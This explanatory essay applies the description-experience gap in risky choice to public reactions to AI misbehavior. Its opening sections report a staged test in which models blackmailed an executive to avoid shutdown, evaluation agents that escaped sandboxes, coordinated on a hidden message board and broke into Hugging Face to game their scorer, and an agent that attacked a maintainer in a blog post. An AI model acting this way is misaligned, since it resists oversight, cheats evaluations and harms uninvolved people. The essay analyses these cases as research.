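# The description-experience gap and public reactions to staged AI misbehavior

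## Staged tests, reported incidents and lived harm

The description-experience gap is a systematic difference between the choices people make when they have only read or heard about a risk and those they make when they have experienced its outcomes. Psychologists have studied it mainly with simple gambles, in which some participants read the odds and others learn them by drawing outcomes one at a time. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) extends the distinction to vaccines, smoking, floods and other risks outside the laboratory. It defines description as words, numbers or images about a risk, and experience as what a person gets from living through events, including the many occasions when nothing bad happens.

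Almost everything the public knows about AI misbehavior comes from descriptions rather than direct experience, and one of the most discussed cases comes from a test in which nobody was at risk of harm. Whether people react less strongly to such tests than to real damage depends on the kind of event, how they learn about it, and what counts as a reaction.

### The blackmail test

In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study by Lynch and colleagues of language models acting as agents. The models could read company data and send emails without a person approving each step. The researchers invented a company and gave the model access to its mailbox. In one scenario, according to The Decoder, the emails showed that a manager was about to shut the model down and was having an extramarital affair. Without being prompted to act maliciously, Claude Opus 4, from Anthropic's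 most capable model family at the time, drafted an email threatening to expose the affair unless the shutdown was stopped.

An earlier version of the scenario, with an engineer in the manager's place, appeared in the technical document that Anthropic released with Claude 4. The later study extended the test to 16 models from several developers. *Teaching Claude why*, a follow-up post by Anthropic, gives a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Opus 4. In press accounts of the study, iAfrica listed rates of 95% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 79% for DeepSeek R1, and The Decoder listed 80% for xAI's Grok 3 Beta.

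Nolan (2025) noted in Fortune that Anthropic had set up the experiments to leave the models few options. A rate of 96% therefore means that the model resorted to blackmail in nearly every run of a situation built to provoke it. It is not an estimate of how often an AI assistant in an ordinary office would do so.

Newer models do far better on the same test. Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in it. That result deserves some caution because a developer can lower the blackmail rate by training on scenarios that resemble the test, and Anthropic found that such training may not carry over to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero that way, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and later models in settings far from its training. Anthropic also acknowledges that its auditing methods cannot yet rule out scenarios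 in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

Outside Anthropic, there is little evidence on newer models. A small replication in *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper on prompting models to reason about ethics, tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and recorded only refusals and hedges. Many of the hedges were answers cut off partway through a refusal. But each model had only about three runs per condition, and a model that blackmailed in 30% of runs would still show no blackmail in three runs about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). The paper calls for harder and less public scenarios.

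The 96% figure that a reader may remember was accurate for one model in 2025. The article that reported it stays online unchanged, even if later models behave differently.

### A test that reached a real company

In July 2026 OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations on several of its models, including an internal research model it had no plans to release. The models were supposed to work in sandboxes, which are virtual computers isolated from the outside world. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around the controls, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion peaked between July 11 and 13. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found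 that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that 700 of them then joined the attack. About a week after the breach, OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible.

The agents were still working on the test when they attacked Hugging Face. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents did this mainly to learn how the evaluation's automated scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting answers they had obtained by cheating. But the machines they broke into belonged to people with no part in the evaluation.

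Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on July 16, 2026, reports that the company had so far found unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. Staff worked around the clock, rebuilt compromised machines and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. They knew at that point that an autonomous agent system had attacked them, but not which model it used. After OpenAI admitted responsibility, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, flew to San Francisco to meet OpenAI's executives. Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for ‘radical transparency’* quotes him asking OpenAI to release the records of what the agents had done and to commit $100 million worth of computing power to help the Hugging Face community build cyber defenses.

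### Three kinds of event

The blackmail test was staged, meaning that researchers built a scenario in which an AI system could misbehave but no real person could come to harm. The executive and the affair were fictional. OpenAI's evaluation also began as a staged test, but it stopped being one when the agents left the sandbox.

The Hugging Face intrusion then fell into different categories for different people. For the engineers who spent those days evicting the intruder, it was lived harm, which is harm that a person has suffered directly, even if it consisted of lost sleep and exposed data rather than injury. For nearly everyone else, it was a reported incident, a real rather than simulated event that the audience knows only from the news. Hugging Face's users fall somewhere between, because the company advised them to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts,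 a small chore that gave them slight direct experience of the event.

A reported incident is thus real in a way that a staged test is not, but the public learns about both through other people's descriptions. A reporter for Fortune (2026), who read Hugging Face's 23-page account of the attack while on the subway, compared it to a "Sci-Fi novel". One commenter under Hugging Face's own disclosure called it the plot of a *Terminator* film. A year earlier, the software developer Simon Willison had described the original blackmail scenario as one of the "most entertaining details" in Anthropic's document. Three remarks are not a survey, but they show that the real break-in and the invented affair each struck someone as a good story. Readers have little besides the word of the people reporting to tell the two apart.

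A smaller case shows the same split between the person harmed and the audience. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting software matplotlib, turned down a code contribution from an account that appeared to belong to an AI agent. The account replied with a link to a blog post attacking him by name (Willison, 2026). It is still unclear how far a human steered the agent, and nobody had claimed ownership of it when Shambaugh followed up on the story in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. By then the technology site Ars Technica had covered the attack and misquoted him, apparently because another AI had invented the words. Readers of that article got a partly false description of an attack that Shambaugh had experienced himself.

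Hertwig and Wulff treat description and experience as the two ends of a continuum. Some descriptions keep more of the original experience than others. For example, a story keeps more than a statistic. Reading a description can also be an experience in itself. On this view, the story of the manager and his affair may be closer to experience than the 96% figure, although both came from the same simulation.

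### Four states of knowledge

A person facing a risk may have learned about it from description, experience, both or neither. Hertwig and Wulff discuss these four cases mainly using the example of vaccinating a child against measles, mumps and rubella.

| State | Hertwig and Wulff's example | What they expect |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | A first-time parent reading about side effects | Rare harms get more weight than their probability warrants |
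| Experience only | A physician who ignores the statistics and goes by past patients | Rare harms usually get too little weight |
| Both | A physician who knows the statistics and has given many vaccinations | Experience often takes precedence |
| Neither | Researchers in Wuhan when reports of a new disease began to emerge | Research on the gap offers no prediction |

A newspaper reader who has never used an AI system belongs in the first row. If the pattern from gambles carries over, that reader would treat AI blackmail as more of a threat than its true frequency justifies. This is a loose extrapolation, because the gambles state the probability of each outcome, while a news story about the blackmail test doesn't give the probability of blackmail in real life. However, Hertwig and Wulff argue that descriptions without numbers can also inflate a risk. Naming the particular harms covered by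 a general warning tends to make people think those harms are more likely.

Someone who uses a chatbot every day and ignores AI news has only their own experience to judge by, and nearly all of it is safe. Hertwig and Wulff illustrate the effect of a long safe record with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance that a run will continue. After *n* days without a bad outcome, the estimated probability of another good day is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). They apply the rule to people living near Mount Vesuvius and call the exercise simplistic. For a year of daily chatbot use without a bad outcome, the rule gives 366/367, or about 99.7%.

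But such a year probably doesn't count as experience of the risk in question. The model in the blackmail test was running a mailbox on its own, which is very different from most chatbot conversations. A user who doesn't notice that a chatbot has deceived them with a false answer will also count that day as safe. Many chatbot users also read the news, which puts them in the third row, where people weigh a described danger against their own experience of nothing going wrong.

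An employee of Hugging Face is also in the third row, but with a very different record. The staff experienced the intrusion before anyone could tell them what had caused it. Explanations came later, including a 37-page report from OpenAI and a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood on August 26.

The last row is the hardest to fill with an AI example. OpenAI's security team may have come close to fitting it in early July, when it dealt with an outage the agents had caused. Another team had seen an agent using the message board in late May, but the people handling the outage did not know the board existed, and they restarted the evaluations after repairing the system.

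### Four meanings of "moves people"

Saying that an event moved people may mean that they now think a harm is more probable, feel fear or anger about it, have changed their own behavior, or support a policy against it. Hertwig and Wulff's review has an example of each. People who imagined committing an armed robbery and getting arrested came to think those events were more likely. Drivers injured in a collision had raised psychological distress for up to three years. After a severe crash, drivers made fewer rapid starts, hard stops and sharp turns, but these partly returned in the third month. On policy, Hertwig and Wulff only conjecture that explicit descriptions of the dangers of secondhand smoke may lead people to support limits on where others can smoke.

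The crash research shows that the four can change separately, since distress outlasted much of the caution. Whether reading about the blackmail test appears to affect someone can therefore depend on which of the four is measured. A reader might raise their estimate that an AI agent would threaten its user, feel little, keep using a chatbot at work and tell a pollster that the government should regulate AI.

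### The claim as an argument

The belief that staged misbehavior moves people less than lived harm rests on several steps, which are easier to examine one at a time:

1. Risks that people have experienced weigh more with them than risks that others have described.
2. A staged test reaches people only as description.
3. Because a staged test has no victims, it lacks what makes a description forceful.
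4. Therefore a staged test moves people less than lived harm does.

The first premise echoes a line from a letter by the poet John Keats: "Nothing ever becomes real till it is experienced". Hertwig and Wulff cite the line but don't take it literally, because well-designed warnings do influence people who have never experienced the danger. The premise also conflates two situations. When people have both a warning and their own experience, the experience often outweighs the warning. But when researchers compare people who have only read the odds with people who have only sampled the outcomes, the readers give rare harms more weight. The second situation is relevant to AI blackmail, which is presumably rare outside tests built to provoke it.

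The second premise is nearly true, except for the few researchers who watch the models at work. But it is equally true of the Hugging Face intrusion for anyone who was not there. It can therefore help explain why Hugging Face's engineers and the public might react differently, but not why the public might react differently to the intrusion than to the blackmail test.

For most people, the comparison that matters is between a description of something staged and a description of something real, and that comparison now depends on the third premise alone. The staged test involves a threat against a fictional man with a secret, while the real intrusion at Hugging Face involved some credentials and a few datasets. The description of the staged test should have more force if that force comes from a person being in trouble, but the description of the intrusion should have more if it comes from knowing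 that somebody really suffered.

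## The description-experience gap in choices about risk

Decision researchers infer how much an outcome weighs with someone from that person's choices, usually between gambles for small sums of money. By that measure, the risk of most rare harms does not weigh more with people when they experience it than when it is described to them, although the risk of common harms can. This partly conflicts with the common claim about staged tests, which assumes that experienced risks weigh more.

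### Decision weights

The oldest rule for comparing gambles is to choose the one with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. A gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32 points and a 90% chance of losing nothing has an expected value of 0.1 × (−32) + 0.9 × 0 = −3.2. That is slightly worse than a certain loss of 3 points, so a person who followed the rule would accept the certain loss.

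Many people do not follow it. The same person may buy a lottery ticket, which offers a tiny chance of a large gain, and also insurance against a tiny chance of a large loss. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, which accounts for both purchases by replacing each probability with a decision weight. Rare outcomes get more weight than their probability warrants, and very likely outcomes get less. One formula that researchers often fit to people's choices is

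*w*(*p*) = δ*p*ᵞ / (δ*p*ᵞ + (1 − *p*)ᵞ)

where *p* is the probability, γ controls how far the curve bends, and δ raises or lowers it. If both equal 1, the weight is simply the probability. If γ is 0.6 and δ stays at 1, a 10% probability gets a weight of about 0.21 and a 90% probability gets about 0.79.

If a loss hurts in proportion to its size, the choice in the example above depends on whether the loss of 32 gets a weight above or below 3/32, or about 0.094. A weight of 0.21 makes the gamble as bad as losing almost 7 points, so the sure loss of 3 looks better. The gamble looks better if the weight is 0.05, because it is then only as bad as losing 1.6 points.

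A decision weight describes how much a possible outcome counts in a person's choice, not how likely the person believes it is. Someone who overweights a rare event may choose as if a 10% risk were a 21% risk and still say, when asked, that the probability is 10%.

### Learning by pressing buttons

Most of the evidence for prospect theory came from people who had read the odds. Decision scientists had studied learning from outcomes in the 1950s and early 1960s, but they largely gave it up, perhaps because participants seemed to need hundreds of rounds before their behavior settled. The newer experiments use a simpler tool. Participants see two buttons on a screen, and each press draws an outcome at random from a gamble that nobody has described to them. Hertwig and Erev, in *The description–experience gap in risky choice* (2009), compare three versions:

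- **Sampling:** Presses are free. Participants try both buttons for as long as they like and then choose one of them for a single draw that counts.
- **Partial feedback:** Every press counts toward the participant's earnings, and the screen shows only the outcome of the button pressed.
- **Full feedback:** Every press counts, and the screen also shows what the other button would have paid.

With partial feedback, participants can learn about a button only by betting on it. Someone who gets a bad result early may avoid that button from then on and never discover that the result was bad luck. Hertwig and Erev call this the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will not jump on a cold one either. The effect may explain why people choose the safe option more often with partial feedback than with full feedback.

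### The same gamble, read and sampled

For *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students at the Technion, a university in Haifa, three choices each from a set of six. Half the students read the odds, and the other half learned about them by sampling the options as often as they liked. Each percentage below therefore comes from 25 people. Each point was worth two cents.

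| Option with the rarest outcome | Alternative | Chose it after reading | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for sure | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 for sure | 72% | 44% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
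| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The first row is the gamble worked through above. Among the students who read the odds, 64% took the sure loss of 3, compared with 28% of those who sampled. The students who read the odds chose as if they gave the loss of 32 more weight than its 10% probability warranted, while those who sampled chose as if they gave it less.

In the second and third rows, the rare outcome is the 20% chance of getting zero, which is good for someone facing a loss and bad for someone hoping to win. In both cases, the samplers again chose as if it would not happen. The two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, and the difference was statistically significant for every choice except the one with a 20% chance of winning 4.

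### How large the gap is

Later studies have found differences well below 36 points. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), combined data from sampling experiments covering more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. They measured the gap in two ways. Choices consistent with underweighting a rare event were 9.7 percentage points more common after sampling than after reading. Prospect theory, with parameters taken from described gambles, predicted choices correctly 13.4 percentage points less often after sampling than after reading. Correcting for publication bias did not change either result.

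The gap was 20.2 points when one option was safe and the other risky, but only about 7.5 when both were risky. This is probably because two risky options can each contain a rare outcome, so underweighting rare outcomes can push the choice in opposite directions. In 40% of the choices between two risky options, overweighting and underweighting predicted the same decision, so no gap could have appeared, compared with only 13% of the choices with a safe option.

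The smaller figure also depends heavily on two studies, which supplied 56% of the choices between risky options. One of them, by Glöckner and colleagues (2016), reported a gap in the opposite direction.

In choices with a safe option, the gap also grew as the rare outcome became rarer. Paying participants according to their choices made no detectable difference to its size.

Wulff and colleagues also looked at a smaller set of partial-feedback studies, in which losses during learning reduced people's earnings, to see whether samplers neglect a rare loss because drawing it loses them no money. The gap in these studies was at least as large. For choices between a safe option and a gamble with a very rare outcome, it exceeded 20 points in both designs.

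### Small samples

The best-supported cause of the gap is that people stop sampling too soon. In the sampling studies, the median participant made 20 draws before choosing, and 14 when one option was safe.

If an event has probability *p* on each draw, the chance of never seeing it in *n* independent draws is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 5% event and 20 draws, this is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. But the typical participant splits the 20 draws between two buttons. With ten draws from the button that can produce the 5% event, the chance of missing it rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Across all the experiments in which people chose when to stop drawing, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of trials.

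People who do see the event often get a wrong impression of how common it is, too. Hertwig and colleagues imagine 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% event. About 285 of them will see it twice, which matches its true frequency. Another 392 will see it once or never, and 323 will see it three times or more. The average across all 1,000 is still two, but with such small samples, more people see the event too rarely than too often.

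The split becomes more lopsided as the event gets rarer. Suppose an AI agent did something harmful on one day in 1,000, independently of other days. After a year of daily use, about 69% of users (0.999³⁶⁵) would never have seen it happen. The other 31% would have seen it at least once in 365 days, which is at least 2.7 times the true rate.

In the Haifa experiment, 25 students sampled a gamble with a 10% chance of loss. Twelve of them saw the loss in less than 10% of their draws, and all 12 chose to gamble. Of the 13 who saw it at least 10% of the time, 6 (46%) gambled, compared with 36% of the people who read the odds. Most of the gap in this choice therefore came from students who had seen fewer losses than expected.

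Stopping early makes the decision easier. In small samples, the two options' average payoffs differed by about 40%, while the expected values of described options differed by 19%. A participant could choose the button with the better average so far without estimating the probabilities. After sampling, 89% of choices fit that rule when the participant had missed an outcome, and 66% did when they had seen them all.

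### Recency and recall

Small samples cannot explain the full-feedback results. Participants in those experiments saw what both buttons paid in each of 100 rounds, yet rare outcomes still influenced their choices less than the probabilities warranted.

One possible explanation for the underweighting of rare events is recency. If people give more weight to recent outcomes, a rare event will usually count for little because it usually hasn't happened recently. In the Haifa experiment, the second half of each student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. Later studies often found no such effect, and the meta-analysis suggests this is because recency appeared when participants chose when to stop but not when the experimenter fixed the number of draws. People may stop once one button seems better, so their last few draws agree with their choice even if they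 remember the earlier ones perfectly well. Wulff and colleagues add that such stopping cannot by itself produce underweighting, which makes recency a weaker explanation than it seemed in 2004.

Alternatively, people may consult only a few memories, however much they have seen. Hertwig and Erev describe a competition in which teams of researchers tried to predict choices in new gambles. A version of prospect theory that overweights rare events won for described gambles. In the leading models for experienced gambles, people recall about five past outcomes of each option and tend to pick the option that did better. If those five are chosen at random, a 5% event will be missing from them 77% of the time (0.95⁵), even for someone who has seen it often. This would account for the full-feedback results. But Hertwig and Erev concede that some of the leading models are not very psychologically plausible,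 and good predictions do not prove that memory works this way.

### Whether sampling error explains everything

In 2006, Fox and Hadar argued that existing psychology could explain the gap. They went back to the Haifa data and replaced the true probabilities with the frequencies that the students had actually seen. Ordinary prospect theory, in which people overweight rare events, then explained the samplers' choices reasonably well. On this account, someone who sees a 10% event only 3% of the time may treat it as a 6% event, overweighting the frequency they saw but still underweighting the true probability.

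Researchers have tried to resolve this by making the frequencies people experience match the ones described to them. Some studies required 100 draws, and others arranged the draws so that the observed frequencies exactly matched the true probabilities. Others let one person sample and then described the resulting frequencies to someone else. The gap still averaged 14.8 points across these studies, ranging from 3.5 to 26.1.

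The methods also have problems. If a sampler never drew the prize of 32, the description passed to the next person offers a choice between nothing for sure and 3 for sure. Both people will take the 3, and their agreement shows little about how either of them weighs a rare event. Wulff and colleagues therefore searched their data for trials in which the observed frequency fell within a tenth of the true probability. A gap remained in the 3,681 trials they found, and it appeared in five of the six gambles that had enough such trials to examine separately.

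Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, took the possible causes apart in a single experiment with 198 participants. One group read the odds of winning various prizes. The others turned over cards from a deck whose two colors stood for the two outcomes, under one of four conditions:

- They saw all 40 cards, knew that this was the whole deck, and had a record of the cards on screen when they chose.
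- They saw all 40 cards and knew it was the whole deck, but had no record.
- They saw all 40 cards and had the record, but did not know that it was the whole deck.
- They had the record but saw only 18 cards, too few to match the true odds exactly.

For the card-turners taken together, the share of choices consistent with overweighting was 9.35 percentage points lower than for the readers, close to the average in the meta-analysis. Of the separate causes, only seeing too few of the rare cards had a statistically significant effect by itself in the comparison of raw choices.

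The researchers then fitted decision weights to the choices. In every condition where participants saw the whole deck, they generally gave rare outcomes too much weight, as readers did. A smaller gap may have remained, since people who had seen the whole deck but had no record of it gave less weight to a small chance of winning than readers did. This suggests that memory plays a part.

These results give Fox and Hadar some support but don't fully confirm their view. With only about 40 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a few points. It also included no losses, so the worst rare outcome was failing to win a prize. Estimates of decision weights from other sampling studies are mixed. Of the 32 analyses that Wulff and colleagues list, 12 found that people underweight rare events after experience and 14 found that they overweight them. Most of the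 others found weights close to the true probabilities or milder overweighting than after description.

Seeing too little of the rare event therefore explains much of the gap, but a smaller gap probably remains when people see enough of it. This remaining gap matters a great deal for theories of preference. It matters less for predicting how people who use AI systems will behave, because no user sees every possible outcome, so ordinary experience always includes the sampling error that experimenters try to remove.

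### What the gap does to the first premise

For rare harms, the gap goes against the premise. Readers in Haifa paid to avoid the 10% chance of losing 32, and most samplers did not. The safest conclusion is that people give rare events less weight when they learn about them from experience than from a description. Whether people also give them less weight than their true probability warrants depends largely on how many they have encountered.

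Experience can make people more cautious when harms are common. When the students faced an 80% chance of losing 4 or a sure loss of 3, 72% of the readers gambled but only 44% of the samplers did, because the samplers had mostly experienced losses. If AI agents often harmed the people using them, the premise might well be true of AI. Hertwig and colleagues drew the line between rare and common at a probability of 20%, a cutoff they called somewhat arbitrary.

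The premise also fails to distinguish experiencing a risk from experiencing the harm itself. Most people who live with a rare risk don't experience the harm, and the experiments provide little evidence about the minority who do. The 13 students who drew the loss of 32 at least as often as expected were, if anything, slightly less cautious than the readers, but 13 people are too few to settle the question, and a loss during free sampling was only a number on a screen. Hertwig and Erev note that rare events, when they happen, often have more impact than their probability warrants.

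The premise can therefore still be true if it is narrowed to the claim that people who have suffered a harm give it more weight than people who have read about it. But this narrower claim does not support comparing the blackmail test with the ordinary experience of AI users, because almost none of them have been blackmailed by an AI.

### From gambles to reports about AI

A decision weight describes how much a probability influences a choice, so measuring one requires a known probability. Reports about AI misbehavior seldom give one. A reader might take the 96% from the blackmail test as the chance that an office assistant will blackmail its user. This is a different error from overweighting a small probability, and a much larger one. A reader who understands the figure must still guess the probability of real harm.

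Some evidence suggests that describing a rare event can give it more weight, even without any numbers. Hertwig and Erev report that rare outcomes appeared to gain influence when experimenters listed the possible outcomes for people who had been sampling. They call this the mere presentation effect. An article that says only that an AI model threatened an executive might have a similar effect. But Hertwig and Erev also note that researchers have yet to explain the power of mere description.

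The kind of harm may matter too. Lejarraga and colleagues (2016) compared choices about money with choices about medical outcomes. Wulff and colleagues list that study's estimates of γ, which controls the shape of the curve relating probabilities to the weights people give them. A value near 0 means that people hardly respond to differences in probability. After description, γ was 0.89 for money and only 0.20 for medical outcomes. After experience, it was 0.81 for money and 0.53 for medical outcomes. If blackmail is more like a medical harm than a financial loss, even an accurate probability in a news report might do little to calm readers.

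The gap is also a difference between choices, and reading a report is not a choice. But some decisions about AI do resemble the gambles. A manager who keeps handling her own email is certain to lose a little time. If she hands the mailbox to an AI agent, she saves that time but takes on a small chance of something much worse. She is choosing between a safe option and a risky one, which is where the gap is widest, and a manager who had only read about the blackmail test might be warier than one who had used such agents for a year. If she had already decided to use an agent and were choosing between two companies' products, both of which can fail in rare ways, the laboratory results suggest the gap would be much smaller.

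Most people who read about the blackmail test face neither decision that day. They may form an opinion or mention the story to a friend, but they make no choice from which a researcher could infer a weight. Participants in the experiments also usually choose with the odds in front of them, whereas a newspaper reader may not face a relevant decision until months later. The gap is a reason to expect reports of rare AI misbehavior to carry more weight than safe experience does. It does not show how much more, and the 20-point figure should not be applied to public opinion.

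### Saying one thing and choosing another

People's estimates of how often a rare event occurs can also differ from what their choices imply. Hertwig and Erev looked at studies that asked samplers how often the rare outcome had occurred. Their estimates were about right or a little too high, yet they chose as if the event mattered less than its probability warranted. Underestimating how often the event had occurred therefore does not explain why they neglected it.

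Ungemach, Chater and Stewart (2009) more directly compared participants' choices with their own probability estimates. According to Wulff and colleagues' summary, participants underweighted rare events even relative to those estimates. A later study by Jarvstad and colleagues, which used a task based on perception and movement, made the same comparison but pointed to overweighting.

One explanation is that people choose based on a handful of memories. A person asked how likely something is to go wrong might draw on the whole record and correctly answer 5%. A minute later, the same person might still believe that but make a choice by thinking of the last few times, when nothing went wrong.

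A study of car radios shows something similar outside the laboratory. Many Israeli drivers paid for a radio with a front panel they could remove to deter thieves, but within a year many had stopped removing it. Hertwig and Erev attribute the change to the drivers' recent experience, which had been uneventful. The drivers probably had not forgotten that thieves steal radios, although the example includes no measure of their beliefs.

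An office worker could likewise tell a pollster that AI agents are quite likely to act against their users, then give one full access to a mailbox that afternoon because the last hundred tasks went smoothly. This conflict between estimate and choice depends on a record of safe use. Someone who has never used an agent would base both on the description alone.

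## Warnings that arrive after long safe use

Many people who read about the blackmail test had already used chatbots for months. Besides the description, they had safe experience, meaning repeated use of something risky without a bad outcome. When people have both, experience often outweighs the warning, but by how much may depend on which came first.

Hertwig and Wulff give an example from South Korea. North Korea carried out 147 missile tests between 1984 and March 2020, along with six nuclear tests. When news of another launch came one morning, a journalist staying in Seoul waited for the sirens, but none sounded and the hotel's breakfast buffet was packed. South Koreans responded quickly and forcefully to COVID-19, so they were not careless about danger in general. Many observers attribute that response to a bad experience in 2015, when the government mishandled an outbreak of the MERS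 coronavirus.

### A warning before or after fifty choices

Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, tested whether a warning has less effect when it comes late. They had 62 students each choose 100 times between two unmarked buttons. One button always paid 10 cents. The other paid 13 cents, except for a 1-in-1,000 chance on each press of losing $15. The risky button paid slightly more on average, about 11.5 cents, so choosing it was reasonable for anyone who could tolerate the possible loss.

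Some randomly chosen participants got a warning before their first choice, and the rest got it after their fiftieth. The warning identified the risky button and gave the exact chance and size of the loss. The late version added that this had been true since the start of the game.

Before the warning, the late group chose the risky button 84% of the time. In the second half, when everyone had read the same warning and made at least 50 choices, the late group took the risk 19% more often than the early group. The figure appears to mean percentage points, which would put the late group at about 63% and the early group at 44%. The late warning therefore reduced risk-taking, but not to the early group's level.

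The difference was significant only at the 10% level, rather than the usual 5%. If timing made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large in up to one experiment in ten. The analysis also left out four people who had lost the $15, because the study was about people whose experience had been safe.

The order of the information should not matter to someone who reasons purely from the odds. With a 1-in-1,000 risk, the chance of 50 safe presses in a row is about 95% (0.999⁵⁰). Once the warning has given the exact odds, those presses provide no further information about the risk.

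### Habit and the moment of decision

Barron and colleagues then ran three variations on the experiment. The percentages show how often each group chose the risky button in the second 50 rounds.

| Study | Participants | What was different | Warned early | Warned late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67 | Participants saw what both buttons paid | 53% | 80% |
| 3 | 46 | As in Study 2, but any loss came at the end | 46% | 71% |
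| 4 | 60 | Participants only watched for the first 50 rounds | 77% | No significant difference |

Study 2 tested whether the hot-stove effect could explain the first result. People who avoided the risky button after an early warning had seen fewer of its good payoffs, which might have kept them away. But the gap remained when everyone saw both buttons' payoffs, this time significant at the 1% level. Study 3 postponed any loss until the end of the session so the researchers could keep all 46 participants in the analysis, and the gap was again about 25 points.

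Habit explains part of the difference between people who got the warning late and those who got it early. In a statistical model of the first three studies, participants who had taken the risk in none of the last five rounds had about a 21% chance of taking it in the next one, compared with about 86% for those who had taken it in all five. Right after the late warning, habits formed before it accounted for about 80% of the difference between the groups, but their influence had almost vanished by the last round. Over the whole second half, at least 70% of the difference came from a more lasting cause. People who got the warning late seemed to give it less weight, even when their recent choices matched those of people who got it early.

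In Study 4, participants watched the outcomes of both buttons for 50 rounds without choosing. An early warning had no detectable advantage in this setup, although 60 people are too few to rule out a modest one. Those who read the early warning and then watched 50 safe outcomes later took the risk 77% of the time. Barron and colleagues conclude that an early warning works best when it arrives as people start making decisions.

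The researchers also gave 50 other people a full written description of both buttons and asked them to decide in advance how to play 100 rounds. When participants had to pick one button for all 100 rounds, only 28% picked the risky one. When they could divide the rounds between the buttons, they gave the risky one 24%. These readers were more cautious than people who had both a warning and experience, in either order. The comparison is loose because the readers made one decision and the others made 100, but it fits the pattern that people give a rare loss more weight when it is described to them.

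### Patients already taking the drug

A similar difference appeared when American regulators issued a warning about cisapride, a drug for stomach disorders. It went on sale in the United States in 1993 and had about 5 million users by 1995. That year the Food and Drug Administration ordered a black-box warning, the strongest it can put on a label, after 61 reported incidents, including four deaths. Smalley and colleagues (2000), cited by Barron and colleagues, reported that use then fell by 17% among first-time users but rose by 2% among repeat users.

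The figures fit the laboratory results, but habit may not be the whole reason. Repeat users had already taken the drug without serious trouble. If some people are more susceptible to a side effect than others, that record is evidence that these users are not among the susceptible. The students pressing buttons had no such evidence, because they all faced the same odds. A new prescription also requires a doctor's decision, whereas a repeat prescription may go through without anyone reconsidering it.

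Barron and colleagues' second example is from late 2003, when the American recording industry sued 261 people for sharing music online. Downloading fell by 14%, but the average number of files per downloader rose from 59 to 63. The researchers take this rise as a sign that the lawsuits had less effect on experienced users. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the average would also have risen if light users had quit and nobody else had changed.

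### Disagreement about earlier experience

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a long safe record weakens a warning. Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2017) reported in *What influences the impact of warning labels in decisions from description-plus-experience* that the amount of experience people had before a warning label appeared made no difference to its effect, though they had expected a long safe record to weaken it. The labels could increase risk-taking, and a label that appeared briefly had the same effect as one that stayed on the screen. The findings appeared in a one-page conference abstract without figures, so their precision is hard to judge.

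Four years later, *Timing of descriptions shapes experience‐based risky choice* (Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and Harvey, 2021) reported three experiments with more complicated results. Descriptions affected people more when they had little experience with the task than when they had a lot, which agrees with the button experiments. But the pattern reversed when participants could also see what the unchosen option would have paid. Participants in the second and third button studies had that information too, and the late warning still had less effect than the early one.

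The preprint *Better early than never* supports the simpler account. In three experiments with 1,037 participants, people used both description and experience when they had both, but descriptions had more influence when they came first. Among people who read the description first, seeing the rare event while sampling did not change their behavior.

A late warning therefore probably has less effect in many situations, but the evidence does not establish this as a general rule. Chatbot users seldom see what would have happened if they had done a task another way, so their situation is closer to the experiments in which people saw only the results of their own choices. In those experiments, both groups of researchers found that long experience weakened the warning's effect, although one of the results was significant only at the 10% level.

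### Three villages

A warning is usually a single message, but people may also get regular reports of when a danger strikes and when it doesn't. These reports can make them less cautious. Ben Newell, a psychologist at the Australian university UNSW, described an experiment on this in an article on the university's website.

In each of 400 rounds, participants, mostly university students, chose which of three simulated villages to live in. The first village was safe but earned them fewer points. In the second, a disaster struck in about 10 of every 100 rounds and hit a small share of the houses. In the third, a disaster struck in about 1 of every 100 rounds but hit a much larger share. The risk to any one house was the same in both dangerous villages, and participants knew the risks before they chose.

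The groups differed only in what they learned about disasters as they played. One group heard about a disaster only when it hit their own house, another when it hit any house in their village, and a third when it hit either of the dangerous villages. People in the third group had the most information and took more risks. Newell's explanation is that full reports kept reminding them that most of the time nothing bad happens.

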